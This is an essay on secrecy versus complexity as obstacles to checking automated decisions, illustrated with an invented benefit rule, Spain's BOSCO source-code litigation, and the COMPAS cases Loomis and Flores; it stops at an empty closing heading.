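# Secrecy and complexity as separate obstacles to overseeing AI decisions

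## Two reasons why a decision by software can resist oversight

Public agencies, courts, banks and employers use software to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that officials rely on. Oversight means that a court, a regulator, an auditor or the affected person can check a decision, contest it and have it corrected. Two obstacles can prevent this. One is secrecy, when someone withholds information about the software. The other is complexity, when the software works in a way too large or tangled to follow, even for a competent reader who has all the information. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) criticizes scholars and policymakers for using "secret", "opaque" and "black box" almost interchangeably, and so losing sight of problems that need different treatment. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but that does not make the software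 any simpler.

Source code is the human-readable instructions of a program. A machine-learning model is software that derives its rule from examples. Its weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine its outputs. Black-box access is permission only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access is permission to inspect and run a system's internals, such as its code or weights.

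### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Many later writers start from three kinds of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters and credit scores. The first comes from intentional secrecy by companies or states, the second from technical illiteracy, and the third from machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful. In the third case, the problem is a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025).

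"Expertise gap" is a less harsh and more exact term than "illiteracy" for an obstacle that a trained specialist could overcome but the person entitled to check the decision cannot. A judge who has never programmed faces an expertise gap when a party hands over source code. Complexity is a separate obstacle, which an engineer faces even when she can see every weight of a large network. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that people competent to understand a machine in principle may still fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through. Complexity can also arise without machine learning. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), an essay on Burrell's article, describes ordinary programs that large teams have cobbled together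 from older code until even experts struggle to trace them.

Burrell claimed that one has to know which form of opacity is present before choosing a remedy. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, people create secrecy deliberately, so they can undo it by changing the laws that protect it or by appointing auditors to examine systems on the public's behalf. The essay proposes countering illiteracy with teaching and with journalists who can explain the systems. These remedies don't help with a model that no human can follow, for which the essay proposes only redesigning the system. In the conclusion that DataEthics' *How the machine ‘thinks’* reproduces, however, Burrell expected no single tool to work and wanted a mix of audits, open alternatives and education that would vary with the application.

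Most cases can be sorted by asking whether a competent reader could answer the question about a decision if the holder disclosed everything. If so, the obstacle was secrecy. If a specialist could answer it but the affected person could not, an expertise gap remains, and someone has to pay for the specialist. If even the specialist could not answer it, the obstacle is complexity. COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, is a case of secrecy by this test if, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) holds, its opacity is a trade secret that forced disclosure could address.

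The test applies to a question about a system rather than to the system as a whole. In Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten separated confidentiality from complexity in much the same way. He argued that complexity is less of an obstacle than people suppose, because anyone who has the whole algorithm can always find out what would have happened if the applicant had been a year older or earned $1,000 more. Complexity does, however, keep people from understanding how the algorithm works as a whole.

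Felten also listed complaints that disclosure and understanding cannot resolve. If a lender considers the colour of an applicant's socks, and the statistics support doing so, the applicant may understand the rule perfectly and still find it absurd or unjust. The applicant's objection is about whether the rule is justified, which the test does not settle.

### One refusal in four versions

Take an invented heating allowance. The agency's whole rule fits in five lines:

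1. Refuse if the household's income last month was above €1,400.
2. Refuse if its savings are above €6,000.
3. Refuse if the applicant has lived at the address for less than six months.
4. Refuse if someone else at the address already receives the allowance.
5. Otherwise, grant.

A woman who normally earns €1,350 a month received €120 in back pay last month, which raised her income to €1,470, and the agency refused her.

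If the agency has published the rule, she can see within a minute that line 1 decided her case, and she can see what to argue. If, for example, the statute uses average income over a year, line 1 is unlawful for everyone it affects. Further disclosure would add nothing here, and the rest of the dispute is about facts and law.

Now suppose the agency keeps the same five lines secret. She receives a refusal without reasons, guesses that her savings were the problem, and appeals on the wrong ground. She may not even know that software was involved; Selbst and Barocas treat secrecy about a system's existence as a separate concern from secrecy about its operation. Disclosing the five lines would solve the whole problem. If the agency disclosed source code instead, she would need a programmer for an hour, which is a small expertise gap. Black-box access would work almost as well, because a rule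 this simple is hard to keep secret from anyone who can query it freely. With an online calculator that returned "grant" or "refuse", she could raise the income figure until the answer changed just above €1,400.

Next the agency replaces the rule with a model trained on past cases. The model consists of 500 decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions with a number at the end of each path. For each applicant, the software adds up one number from each tree, and the agency refuses anyone whose total falls below a cut-off. Suppose the agency records 20 yes/no facts about each applicant and every path runs through four questions. Each tree then has 15 questions and 16 endings, so the model has 7,500 questions and 8,000 numbers.

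If the agency published all of it, a reviewer could trace one applicant's result by hand. Four questions in each of 500 trees makes 2,000 look-ups, which would take about half an hour at one per second, followed by a long sum. Finding the general pattern would take much longer, because twenty yes/no facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. At one minute per combination, eight hours a day, a reviewer would need almost 2,200 working days. A computer could list every result quickly, but somebody would still have to make sense of a table with a million rows.

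The number of combinations does not by itself explain the difficulty, since the rule "grant if at least ten of the twenty answers are yes" covers the same million cases in one line. The trees are hard to understand when no such short statement reproduces what they do. Selbst and Barocas name the properties that make a model easier to hold in the mind: few variables, each with a steady effect that always goes in the same direction, and no sudden jumps. A set of trees can lack all of these. "Has the applicant moved in the past year?" may sit below different questions in different trees, so that a yes lowers one person's total and raises another's. The effect of having moved may depend on which of the 524,288 possible combinations of the other 19 answers an applicant has. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable once a person can no longer work out mentally how its inputs become outputs.

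Publication still achieves a lot. Anyone can read the list of 20 facts and check whether it includes, say, place of birth. The refused woman, or an adviser with a laptop, can rerun her case with each answer changed in turn, which takes 20 runs, and then with each pair changed, which takes another 190. If she learns that she was refused only because a move was recorded wrongly, she has grounds for appeal.

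Felten makes this point, and it seems right for an individual appeal. One reader of the post objected that the big picture matters too, and that some models respond erratically. Knowing the results for an extra $500, $1,000 and $1,500 of income need not reveal the result for an extra $501. The objection is strong when a court is deciding whether the agency should use the model at all, because the court then wants to know how the model treats people in general, and a collection of individual hypothetical results is a poor substitute for that.

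If the agency keeps the trees secret, the applicant has no general account of how the model decides and can't see how different inputs would change the result. Publishing the trees would give her the list of inputs and allow reruns and testing by outsiders, but it would not give her the five readable lines.

### Why holders keep the workings secret

Competition is the reason companies give most naturally for secrecy. A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A firm that has paid to develop a scoring formula does not want rivals to copy it for nothing. Holders also fear gaming, in which people who know the rule make themselves look eligible when they are not. Google has both worries about PageRank, the formula behind its search rankings. Security is the third reason, and it is often a fear of gaming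 by more dangerous people, such as tax evaders or terrorists who learn whom the authorities select for checks. An institution may also give more than one reason. New York City officials have defended the secrecy of the city's school admissions lottery by citing both trade secrecy and the risk of gaming by parents, according to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*.

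The strength of the competition argument depends largely on who paid for the software. The same article points out that trade secrecy is supposed to let innovators recover their investment before others copy the result. An agency that wrote its own rule has no investment to recover from a market, and a vendor that built a system to order has already recovered its costs through the contract. The argument therefore applies only to products that a vendor develops for commercial use or sells off the shelf. Even for these, the protection can last longer than the vendor needs to recover its investment, because trade-secret law normally lets rivals buy a product and take it apart, but they can't do this with a scoring system that runs inside someone else's office.

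Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosure seriously raises the risk of people gaming the system only if four conditions all hold. The rule must rely on a weak proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. The disclosure must concern something that people can change. Changing it must be worth the effort or expense. And the change must improve how they look to the system without improving their true eligibility.

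Line 2 of the heating rule meets all four. A family with €7,000 in the bank can leave €2,000 with a cousin for a month, at almost no cost and without becoming poorer. Line 3 does not meet all four, because an applicant who waits out the six months has actually become eligible. Line 1 is hard to cheat if employers report wages directly. So the agency could publish most of its rule safely, and it could fix line 2 by counting average savings over a year. Cofone and Strandburg recommend strengthening a proxy in this way instead of keeping it secret. The agency could also show the sensitive part only to an auditor, who is not applying for the allowance.

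They also argue that complexity itself makes a system harder to game, since people cannot tell which changes would help. That holds when an agency discloses only the list of inputs, but it is less convincing when the agency publishes the whole model, because the adviser who runs 210 variations to find an error could also run them to find a loophole.

People do game decision formulas. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines the score that Colombia used to target social welfare programmes. When local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This is good evidence that a known formula encourages abuse, but weaker evidence for hiding formulas from applicants, since the paper describes corruption that followed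 a release to officials.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) used a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya to measure how much disclosing a decision rule reduces its predictive performance. A phone app recorded how participants used their phones and offered them money, up to 1,000 shillings in one version, if it classified them as, say, high earners. When the researchers revealed details of the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. They also built a rule that took into account how easily people could fake each behaviour (sending more texts is easy, receiving more calls is harder). Its performance fell by about 8%. These figures come from a small game in which the researchers invited people to cheat, so they may not carry over to decisions about pensions or prison sentences. But the experiment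 does show that a designer can estimate and reduce the loss in performance caused by openness.

### When secrecy and complexity occur together

A holder can keep secret a model that nobody could read anyway, and can then also argue that there is no point in disclosing what no one would understand. Cofone and Strandburg, in their 2026 article, call this kind of inscrutability "cover" for refusing to release things that people could understand, such as the objective that the developers set, the input variables and the data. In the heating case, the 20 questions fit on one page, and the 8,000 numbers behind them are no excuse for withholding that page. Strandburg had earlier voiced a similar suspicion about the gaming argument, telling NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that it sometimes seemed to be an excuse to avoid debating trade secrecy or how unexplainable an algorithm really is.

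Complexity is also partly a choice. The agency replaced five readable lines with trees. Cofone and Strandburg warn that designers may pick an opaque system when a transparent one would do the job nearly as well, and they cite research finding that more explainable models lose varying amounts of performance, often small. They argue from incentives and do not count how often holders do this. Some vendors who call their model inexplicable will be telling the truth, but outsiders cannot tell which ones until a competent reader gets the model and tries to follow it. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore start with figures that do not reveal the formula, such as error rates for different groups, and make the holder justify further secrecy if those look bad.

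## BOSCO: a Spanish benefit rule kept in secret code

Spain has a real counterpart to the invented agency that kept its short rule secret. BOSCO is government software that checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. The discount was 25% or 40% in 2018, according to the market regulator, CNMC (2018). It is 42.5% or 57.5% until the end of 2026, according to Qué!'s *Bono social eléctrico* (2026). In one respect BOSCO is an even simpler case than the heating allowance, because the government had published the rule itself as a decree and withheld only the software's version of it.

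### What BOSCO checks

Royal Decree 897/2017 sets the criteria for the discount. Its preamble, printed in the official gazette, BOE (2017), describes income limits that rise if someone in the family has certain special circumstances. Some groups qualify regardless of income. Families under a lower set of limits count as severely vulnerable and get a larger discount. Within that category, the decree separately identifies people at risk of social exclusion.

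Electricity suppliers use BOSCO to check whether an applicant meets these criteria. The program is connected to tax and social security databases and handles sensitive facts such as disability or gender violence, according to the Supreme Court judgment that ended the dispute (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The supplier issues any refusal but relies on BOSCO's result. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, notes that applicants had no chance to put their case beforehand and could only complain to consumer services afterwards. BOSCO gave no reasons for its results, which left applicants little basis for a complaint.

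### How Civio found the errors

In 2018, Civio, a Madrid foundation that investigates public bodies, worked with the CNMC to build an online tool that told people whether they were entitled to the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) recounts that dozens of applicants who believed they had been wrongly refused called the foundation, which then asked for information about the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* (2019) gives the example of a retired widow who applies on the basis of her income, which is over the limit. BOSCO rejects her automatically, even though she may still qualify because of her status.

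The calls made Civio suspicious, and after months of appeals the foundation received design papers explaining how the system worked. These confirmed its suspicion without it having to read any code. They showed that the program turned down people who had a right to the discount, and Civio reported the errors to the government, according to its *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024).

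It is much less clear how many people the errors affected. AlgorithmWatch reports that by the end of 2018 the authorities had approved close to 1.5 million of an estimated 4.5 million eligible people, and had turned down over half a million applicants. Some of those refusals were presumably correct. Other eligible people were put off by the paperwork or had never heard of the discount, and some well-off large families may not have bothered to apply. Tahirí Moreno writes of thousands of wrongly rejected applicants, which is plausible, but BOSCO's errors do not explain the whole gap between the number eligible and the number approved.

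### The state's objections

Civio had asked the Ministry for the Ecological Transition for the program's technical specification, test results, source code, and any other document that showed how it worked, according to Susana de la Sierra's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* (El Derecho, 2026). The ministry did not reply, and in November 2018 Civio complained to Spain's Transparency Council, which reviews refusals of information requests. In February 2019 the Council granted everything except the code. It dismissed the ministry's national and public security arguments, de la Sierra notes, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code.

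Civio went to court, and the first two courts sided more firmly with the state than the Council had. A central administrative court ruled against Civio in December 2021 and reinstated public security as a ground for refusal. The National Court upheld that ruling in April 2024. Civio had to pay costs of €2,000 and then €1,500.

The National Court reasoned that the state, like a company, can own intellectual property rights in software it buys or writes. That may be correct, but it does not explain how disclosure would harm the owner. The ministry had developed BOSCO itself and was not selling it. Fear that applicants would game the system could hardly justify the secrecy either, because anyone can read the income limits in the decree.

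The security objection had more substance. It rested mainly on a report by an official at the Ministry of Industry, which runs BOSCO for the energy ministry. The official argued that someone who studied the code might discover a flaw that nobody else knew of. Neither the ministry's staff nor its antivirus tools would then recognize an attack, and the attacker would have time to read or alter the personal data in BOSCO and perhaps in connected databases. The official also warned that attackers might mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or use its image for phishing. Civio answered that the code should not contain the passwords to other agencies' databases, and that the ministry's branding was already on all its websites.

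The central worry is reasonable because attackers do read source code, but the same argument would cover every program the state runs. Most of the dangers in the report also concern the servers and database connections, which can be separated from the eligibility rule. Civio used this distinction at the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025, asking for just the part or line that determines eligibility if the judges would not grant the whole code, so that it could compare that code with the legal criteria.

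There are other ways to limit the risk. AlgorithmWatch reports that in one German case, officials let a requester read the code of an auditing tool on a screen at the ministry. American courts use protective orders, which let named people see confidential material for a lawsuit and forbid any other use.

The National Court also adopted the state's lawyer's argument that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that courts could still check whether the resulting decision was lawful. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as de la Sierra explains, BOSCO's result feeds into a private company's decision about a bill, so a refused applicant has to use consumer law and cannot simply challenge an administrative act in court. The applicant would also be challenging the refusal without knowing the reason for it.

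### How the Supreme Court weighed them

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025, in judgment 1119/2025. The Transparency Council had by then changed its mind and withdrawn from the case, so only the state still opposed the appeal.

The court did not reject either objection in principle, but it required the state to show a specific harm that judges could weigh against the public interest in the code. On intellectual property, the state had shown only a "mere risk of potential harm", as Civio quotes the judgment in translation. The court also held that intellectual property protection was weaker because a public body owned the program and used it for a public service with no market to exploit.

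The court accepted that opening code can create security risks, but said that designers can generally foresee them and build the software accordingly. It noted that the source code contains no applicants' data, and reasoned that if opening code were itself a breach, nobody could ever obtain any public program. The judges added that outside readers may find flaws and so make a system safer, and cited Radar Covid, the contact-tracing app whose code the government had published during the pandemic. They admitted that this benefit was as hypothetical as the risk. They thought the lower courts had accepted the state's technical reports at face value and had not weighed the interests in this particular case.

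The court weighed this against the kind of decision BOSCO makes. The program acts automatically and gives no reasons, and one mistake in it has a "multiplier effect" that a clerk's mistake on a single form does not. The people affected are by definition vulnerable. The court also observed that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work properly.

Under the ruling, access to public information is a constitutional right that a person can enforce against the administration, so an agency cannot refuse access by citing an exception in general terms. Agencies that automate decisions must also give citizens the information they need to understand the basic features of the process, which "may require" access to source code. Tahirí Moreno stresses the words "may require" and reads the judgment as not granting a general right to code. Civio says that the ruling now applies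 to any public program that affects citizens. Tahirí Moreno's more cautious reading fits the wording better, since the court insists on weighing the risks case by case.

Spain now goes further than some other European countries in opening government source code. France's information authority decided in 2015 that source code is an administrative document like any other, and a 2016 law confirmed this. But in 2019 the country's highest administrative court refused to order publication of an algorithm that a university used to select students. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the free-software campaign group FSFE, reports that a Dutch court kept the code of parliament's debate-streaming app closed.

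### Did Civio need the code?

Tahirí Moreno welcomes much of the judgment but says the court got an elementary fact wrong. He thinks nobody needs BOSCO's source code to verify errors in how it applies the decree.

The history of the case partly supports him. Civio found BOSCO's errors by reading the design papers. The tool it built with the CNMC also shows that outsiders could write their own version of the rule from the published law. The decree and the widow's papers are enough to determine whether she qualifies, without BOSCO's code.

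Part of his criticism depends on how one reads the question before the court. He says the order admitting the appeal limited the purpose of access to verifying whether a person meets the requirements. If so, he is right that code is the wrong thing to ask for. But the Spanish wording is ambiguous. The question was whether the state must provide the source code of "la aplicación informática para determinar si se cumplen los requisitos", and the words from "para" onward can just as easily describe the purpose of the program as the purpose of access. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court calls BOSCO an application developed to determine whether the requirements are met. On this reading, the court had to decide whether citizens may check the program rather than one applicant's eligibility.

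Design papers are not enough to check the program, because they describe only what the programmers were supposed to build. Suppose a household whose income is exactly at the limit qualifies for the discount under both the decree and the design, but a programmer typed "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". BOSCO would refuse every household exactly at the limit, and the design papers would not show the error. The ministry's test results would show it only if somebody had tested that value.

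Outsiders could also compare BOSCO's decisions with their own calculations, but they would need many real cases. The cases that reach Civio are a skewed sample because people may call when they wrongly lose a discount but have no reason to call when they wrongly receive one. Tahirí Moreno is therefore right that outsiders can find some errors without the code, including the ones that started the dispute, but he overstates this if he means all errors.

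### After the judgment

At the end of 2025 the ministry had still not given Civio the code, and Civio's management report for that year made enforcement of the ruling a goal for 2026. Civio publishes its case files in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. In August 2026 that collection included BOSCO's functional analysis and use cases, but no source code. The ministry may have delivered the code since then, or Civio may have received it without publishing it. So far, the known corrections to BOSCO come from the papers that the Transparency Council released in 2019. The seven-year fight for the code has set a precedent but has not led to any published findings about the program.

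The precedent has not ended similar refusals. Galicia's regional government will not share the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers, and the region's transparency commission supports the refusal. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that they fear losing their "return on investment" and cite unspecified security problems. Civio has taken the case to Galicia's high court and says that the Supreme Court already dismissed the security argument. The Supreme Court dismissed it only for BOSCO and left room for better-documented risks in other systems, but an unspecified risk should fail the same test.

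### What the code can settle

Reading BOSCO's code could settle most questions about the program because the decree defines the right answers. A reader can look in the code for the condition that matches each clause of the decree. If a condition is missing, a threshold is wrong or the program stops checking too early, the reader has found an error and can describe everyone it affects.

The comparison is possible because people wrote the program's rules. Tahirí Moreno notes that BOSCO is not an AI system under the European Union's AI Act. In *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, distinguishes systems that follow explicit rules entered by people from those that learn from data. Understanding BOSCO's code would still take expertise, and a programmer would need help from someone who knows energy law.

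Some disputes would remain. Where the decree is vague, the code shows which interpretation the ministry chose, but a court still has to decide whether that interpretation is correct. The code also does not show what data BOSCO received in a particular case. If a tax record still counts the income of a son who has moved out, BOSCO may wrongly refuse the household even if its code is correct. To contest that refusal, the family needs the record of what BOSCO looked up and when.

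Code released now may well differ from the code that refused people in 2018, because Civio reported errors so that the government could fix them. A reader who does not find the widow's problem in the released code cannot tell whether the ministry fixed it or whether it was somewhere else. Dated copies of the earlier versions would help, but the reader would still have to trust that the ministry had run those versions on its servers, unless the ministry used cryptographic methods that can prove which program produced a result.

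## COMPAS in court: Loomis, Flores and access to a trade secret

A COMPAS score can't be checked against a published rule, as a BOSCO result could be checked against a decree, because COMPAS estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and no law defines the correct estimate. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's majority opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) explains that the developer, Northpointe (now equivant), designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The software uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Judges and parole boards now use the scores too. Northpointe treats how it weighs the answers as a trade secret.

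### Loomis: a sentence and a secret score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dismissed shooting charges. The judge received a presentence report with a COMPAS assessment attached, which put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. According to the report, the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

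Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. They also have a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS compares a person with a group. Finally, COMPAS took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. It accepted that a sentence decided by group data might violate due process, but held that a judge may weigh the score together with facts about the individual. It also held that a tool may use sex to improve its accuracy, and found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on the defendant's sex. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, which a specialist with access to the formula could have settled quickly. The state said that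 the software only compared men with other men, while Loomis suspected that it counted being male as a risk factor in itself.

### What Loomis could check

The argument about accuracy had stronger precedents. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied on part of a presentence report that the defence had never seen. Wisconsin's courts applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties. Loomis compared the secret formula to the withheld part of that report, but Bradley called the analogy imperfect. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, and it listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 previous arrests. He could correct wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

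This does protect a defendant against wrong inputs. If Loomis had had 10 arrests instead of 12, the corrections department could have corrected the answer and run the software again, and everyone would have seen whether his scores changed. But he had no way to ask whether 12 arrests deserved the weight COMPAS gave them. If his lawyer had told the judge that Loomis no longer saw his old criminal associates, nobody in the courtroom would have known how much the score already reflected that. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, pointed out that the judge also did not know what population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

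The Supreme Court also relied on the sentencing judge's statement that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. It concluded that "other independent factors" supported the sentence, but these factors were probably not very independent of the scores. According to a Northpointe guide that the court cites, the scores depend largely on criminal history. The questions covered how often Loomis had returned to custody while on parole or faced a new charge while on probation, and the judge had already counted his history on supervision against him. If COMPAS mostly restated that history, its agreement with the judge confirmed little, and the judge may have counted the same facts twice. Without the weights, Loomis could not show how much the scores overlapped with the judge's own findings.

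### What a warning can do

The court restricted how judges may use the scores rather than requiring disclosure. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. These limits are hard to apply. A judge who rules out probation partly because of a high score, as Loomis's did, is in practice using the score to help send someone to prison.

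The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
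- Users must keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change.

The full list at the end of the opinion adds that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not particular high-risk individuals, and that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

Warnings like these can stop a judge from reading a score of eight out of ten as a measured fact about the defendant. They also give defence lawyers an official text to quote, and might lead the state to carry out the missing validation study. They are much less useful to a judge deciding how much weight to give the score. She would need to know whether it is too high or too low for this defendant, and by roughly how much, but the warnings apply equally to every defendant. She can ignore the score or trust it less, with no basis for deciding how much less.

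In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion. She wanted judges who consider COMPAS to explain their reasoning meaningfully on the record, including the tool's strengths and weaknesses. This would at least let an appeal court see how a judge had interpreted the score. But it is a lot to ask of a judge who cannot see the method, and Abrahamson admitted that the Supreme Court itself had struggled to understand the tool. At the hearing, the judges repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, which Abrahamson would have accepted.

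### Flores: the order to produce the formula

Five years later, a federal court in New York did order Northpointe to hand over part of the method. Carlos Flores was 17 when he took part in a robbery in which an accomplice shot dead an off-duty police officer. He was sentenced to 21 years to life and served 37. The state's Board of Parole refused him ten times before releasing him in 2018, according to the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022). He and other people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as minors sued the board's members, arguing that the Constitution entitles them to a meaningful chance of release once they have matured.

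COMPAS was one part of the suit. New York's rules require the board to consider an applicant's scores and to give individual reasons if it refuses release despite them. The complaint cites testimony from the board's chair that only the commissioner who leads an interview has the whole file. The one or two others get a short packet of four items, including the COMPAS report. The plaintiffs alleged that commissioners relied on the scores without knowing how COMPAS treated youth, and that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against an applicant. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was 13 when he was convicted. By 26, he had a high score for the risk of felony violence, and the board had refused him release three times.

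In *Flores v. Stanford*, documents that Northpointe had already produced confirmed that COMPAS used age but did not show how it weighed age. On 12 February 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York therefore ordered the company, which was not a defendant, to produce its norm-group data and the two regression models for its general and violent recidivism scales. Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy gave these details in an opinion she issued that September.

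The simplest regression model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it subtracts 0.05 points for every year of age and adds 0.25 for every previous arrest. A 26-year-old then scores 1.5 points more than a 56-year-old with the same record, the same difference that six more arrests would make. A reader can calculate this from the weights alone, but whether 1.5 points is a big difference depends on the norm group, a collection of offenders from several jurisdictions. Northpointe uses their data to build the models and to convert raw scores into the results that commissioners see. The plaintiffs also wanted to know whether the data were statistically suitable for people who had committed their crimes as minors. Thompson had found this kind of information missing in Wisconsin.

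McCarthy also strictly limited access. Under a protective order that the two sides drew up two weeks later, only eight named lawyers could read the material, and they could use it only for this lawsuit. They could not discuss it with their clients or put its contents in a public court filing, and they had to return or destroy it when the lawsuit ended. An expert could see it only if Northpointe agreed in writing or the court overruled its objection.

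The ban on telling clients applied to both sides. The defendants were the parole commissioners, so they could not learn from the lawsuit how Northpointe calculated the COMPAS scores they had to consider in their decisions.

### Northpointe's objection to Cynthia Rudin

The plaintiffs wanted to show the material to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who argues that simple public models predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Northpointe refused and asked the court to deny her access. It called the material its "most proprietary information" and said showing it to her would threaten the company's "very existence".

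Northpointe's case for secrecy was better than the Spanish government's. It sells COMPAS commercially, and a regression formula can be a short list of numbers that a rival or a county could copy for free. If the numbers got out, no court could make them secret again. The plaintiffs did not dispute that the numbers were trade secrets until oral argument, and McCarthy rejected the challenge in her written opinion because it came too late. Rudin was also an unusual person to trust with the numbers, because she had said publicly that someone should put Northpointe out of business, and she and her colleagues had tried to work out the formula from outside.

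Northpointe's argument that the formula was barely relevant was also partly persuasive. All the named plaintiffs except Delima had favourable scores when the board denied them parole. A panel praised Lawrence Bartley's "overall low COMPAS score" before keeping him in prison. The main obstacle in such cases was the commissioners' poorly explained judgement, which disclosing the software would not remedy. McCarthy answered that the weight COMPAS gave to youth mattered to the constitutional claims regardless of each man's score.

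To decide whether Rudin could have access, McCarthy weighed the plaintiffs' need for their chosen expert against the risk to the company. She considered whether Rudin took part in competitive decisions or related scientific research, how likely an accidental leak was, how much hardship a refusal would cause, and the timing and scope of the restriction. She also considered whether another expert could do the job.

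McCarthy found Rudin's comments troubling but did not accept that a fierce critic was as dangerous to Northpointe as a competitor. Rudin had never worked for a rival company and swore that she had no plans to. She had handled confidential material before and had agreed under oath to obey the protective orders. A leak would have gained her little and badly damaged her career. McCarthy thought it hard to imagine anyone disclosing specific numerical values by accident. McCarthy added that any harm would be financial, and that a court could usually remedy it with an injunction or damages. Damages are less reassuring for a company that fears for its survival, since a professor probably could not pay what the company is worth.

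The opinion is weakest on scientific research. Under the test McCarthy quoted, research on the same subject is a reason for caution, and Rudin's work on COMPAS clearly fits that description. McCarthy concentrated instead on whether Rudin influenced a competitor's decisions. She reasoned that Rudin could go on arguing for openness without using the numbers. That is true of the policy argument but less clearly true of Rudin's attempts to reconstruct the formula, because anyone reading a later paper might wonder whether she had worked out a result or remembered it. McCarthy warned Rudin not to give even the impression of having used the material outside the case. A protective order can therefore make it harder for the best-informed outside critics to publish on the system they have seen.

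### Lawyers who could not read what they had won

On 28 September 2021, McCarthy overruled the objection, mainly because some of the plaintiffs' lawyers already had the regression models and the data but could not understand them without Rudin. She accepted the lawyers' statement that their own review was "useless" without technical help.

The order of 12 February had ended the secrecy for these lawyers, but an expertise gap remained. The finding rests on what the lawyers said about themselves, which they had a motive to say, but it is believable. A lawyer could learn in an afternoon that a negative weight on age means higher scores for the young. It takes a statistician to judge whether other inputs, such as age at first offence, repeat the effect of age, or whether the norm group includes enough people who committed serious crimes as children. Northpointe said that the plaintiffs could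 find another expert. McCarthy doubted that many people had both Rudin's technical skill and her knowledge of criminal justice, and thought that finding and briefing a replacement would delay a case already three years old.

The opinion gives no reason to think that the formula was also too complex for Rudin. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York did, however, make her work harder. Although Rudin had offered to keep the files on a password-protected computer, McCarthy required that Rudin receive Northpointe's material on paper, and forbade her to copy, scan, duplicate or "manipulate" it. Rudin could use a list of weights on paper, but to check whether a dataset suits young offenders, she would have to sort it, split it into groups and recalculate. If McCarthy meant the ban literally, Rudin could read the norm-group data but could not properly analyse them.

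Access also came too late to help some of the people who had asked for it. Flores and Bartley had left prison and finished their parole by the date of the ruling.

### How Flores ended

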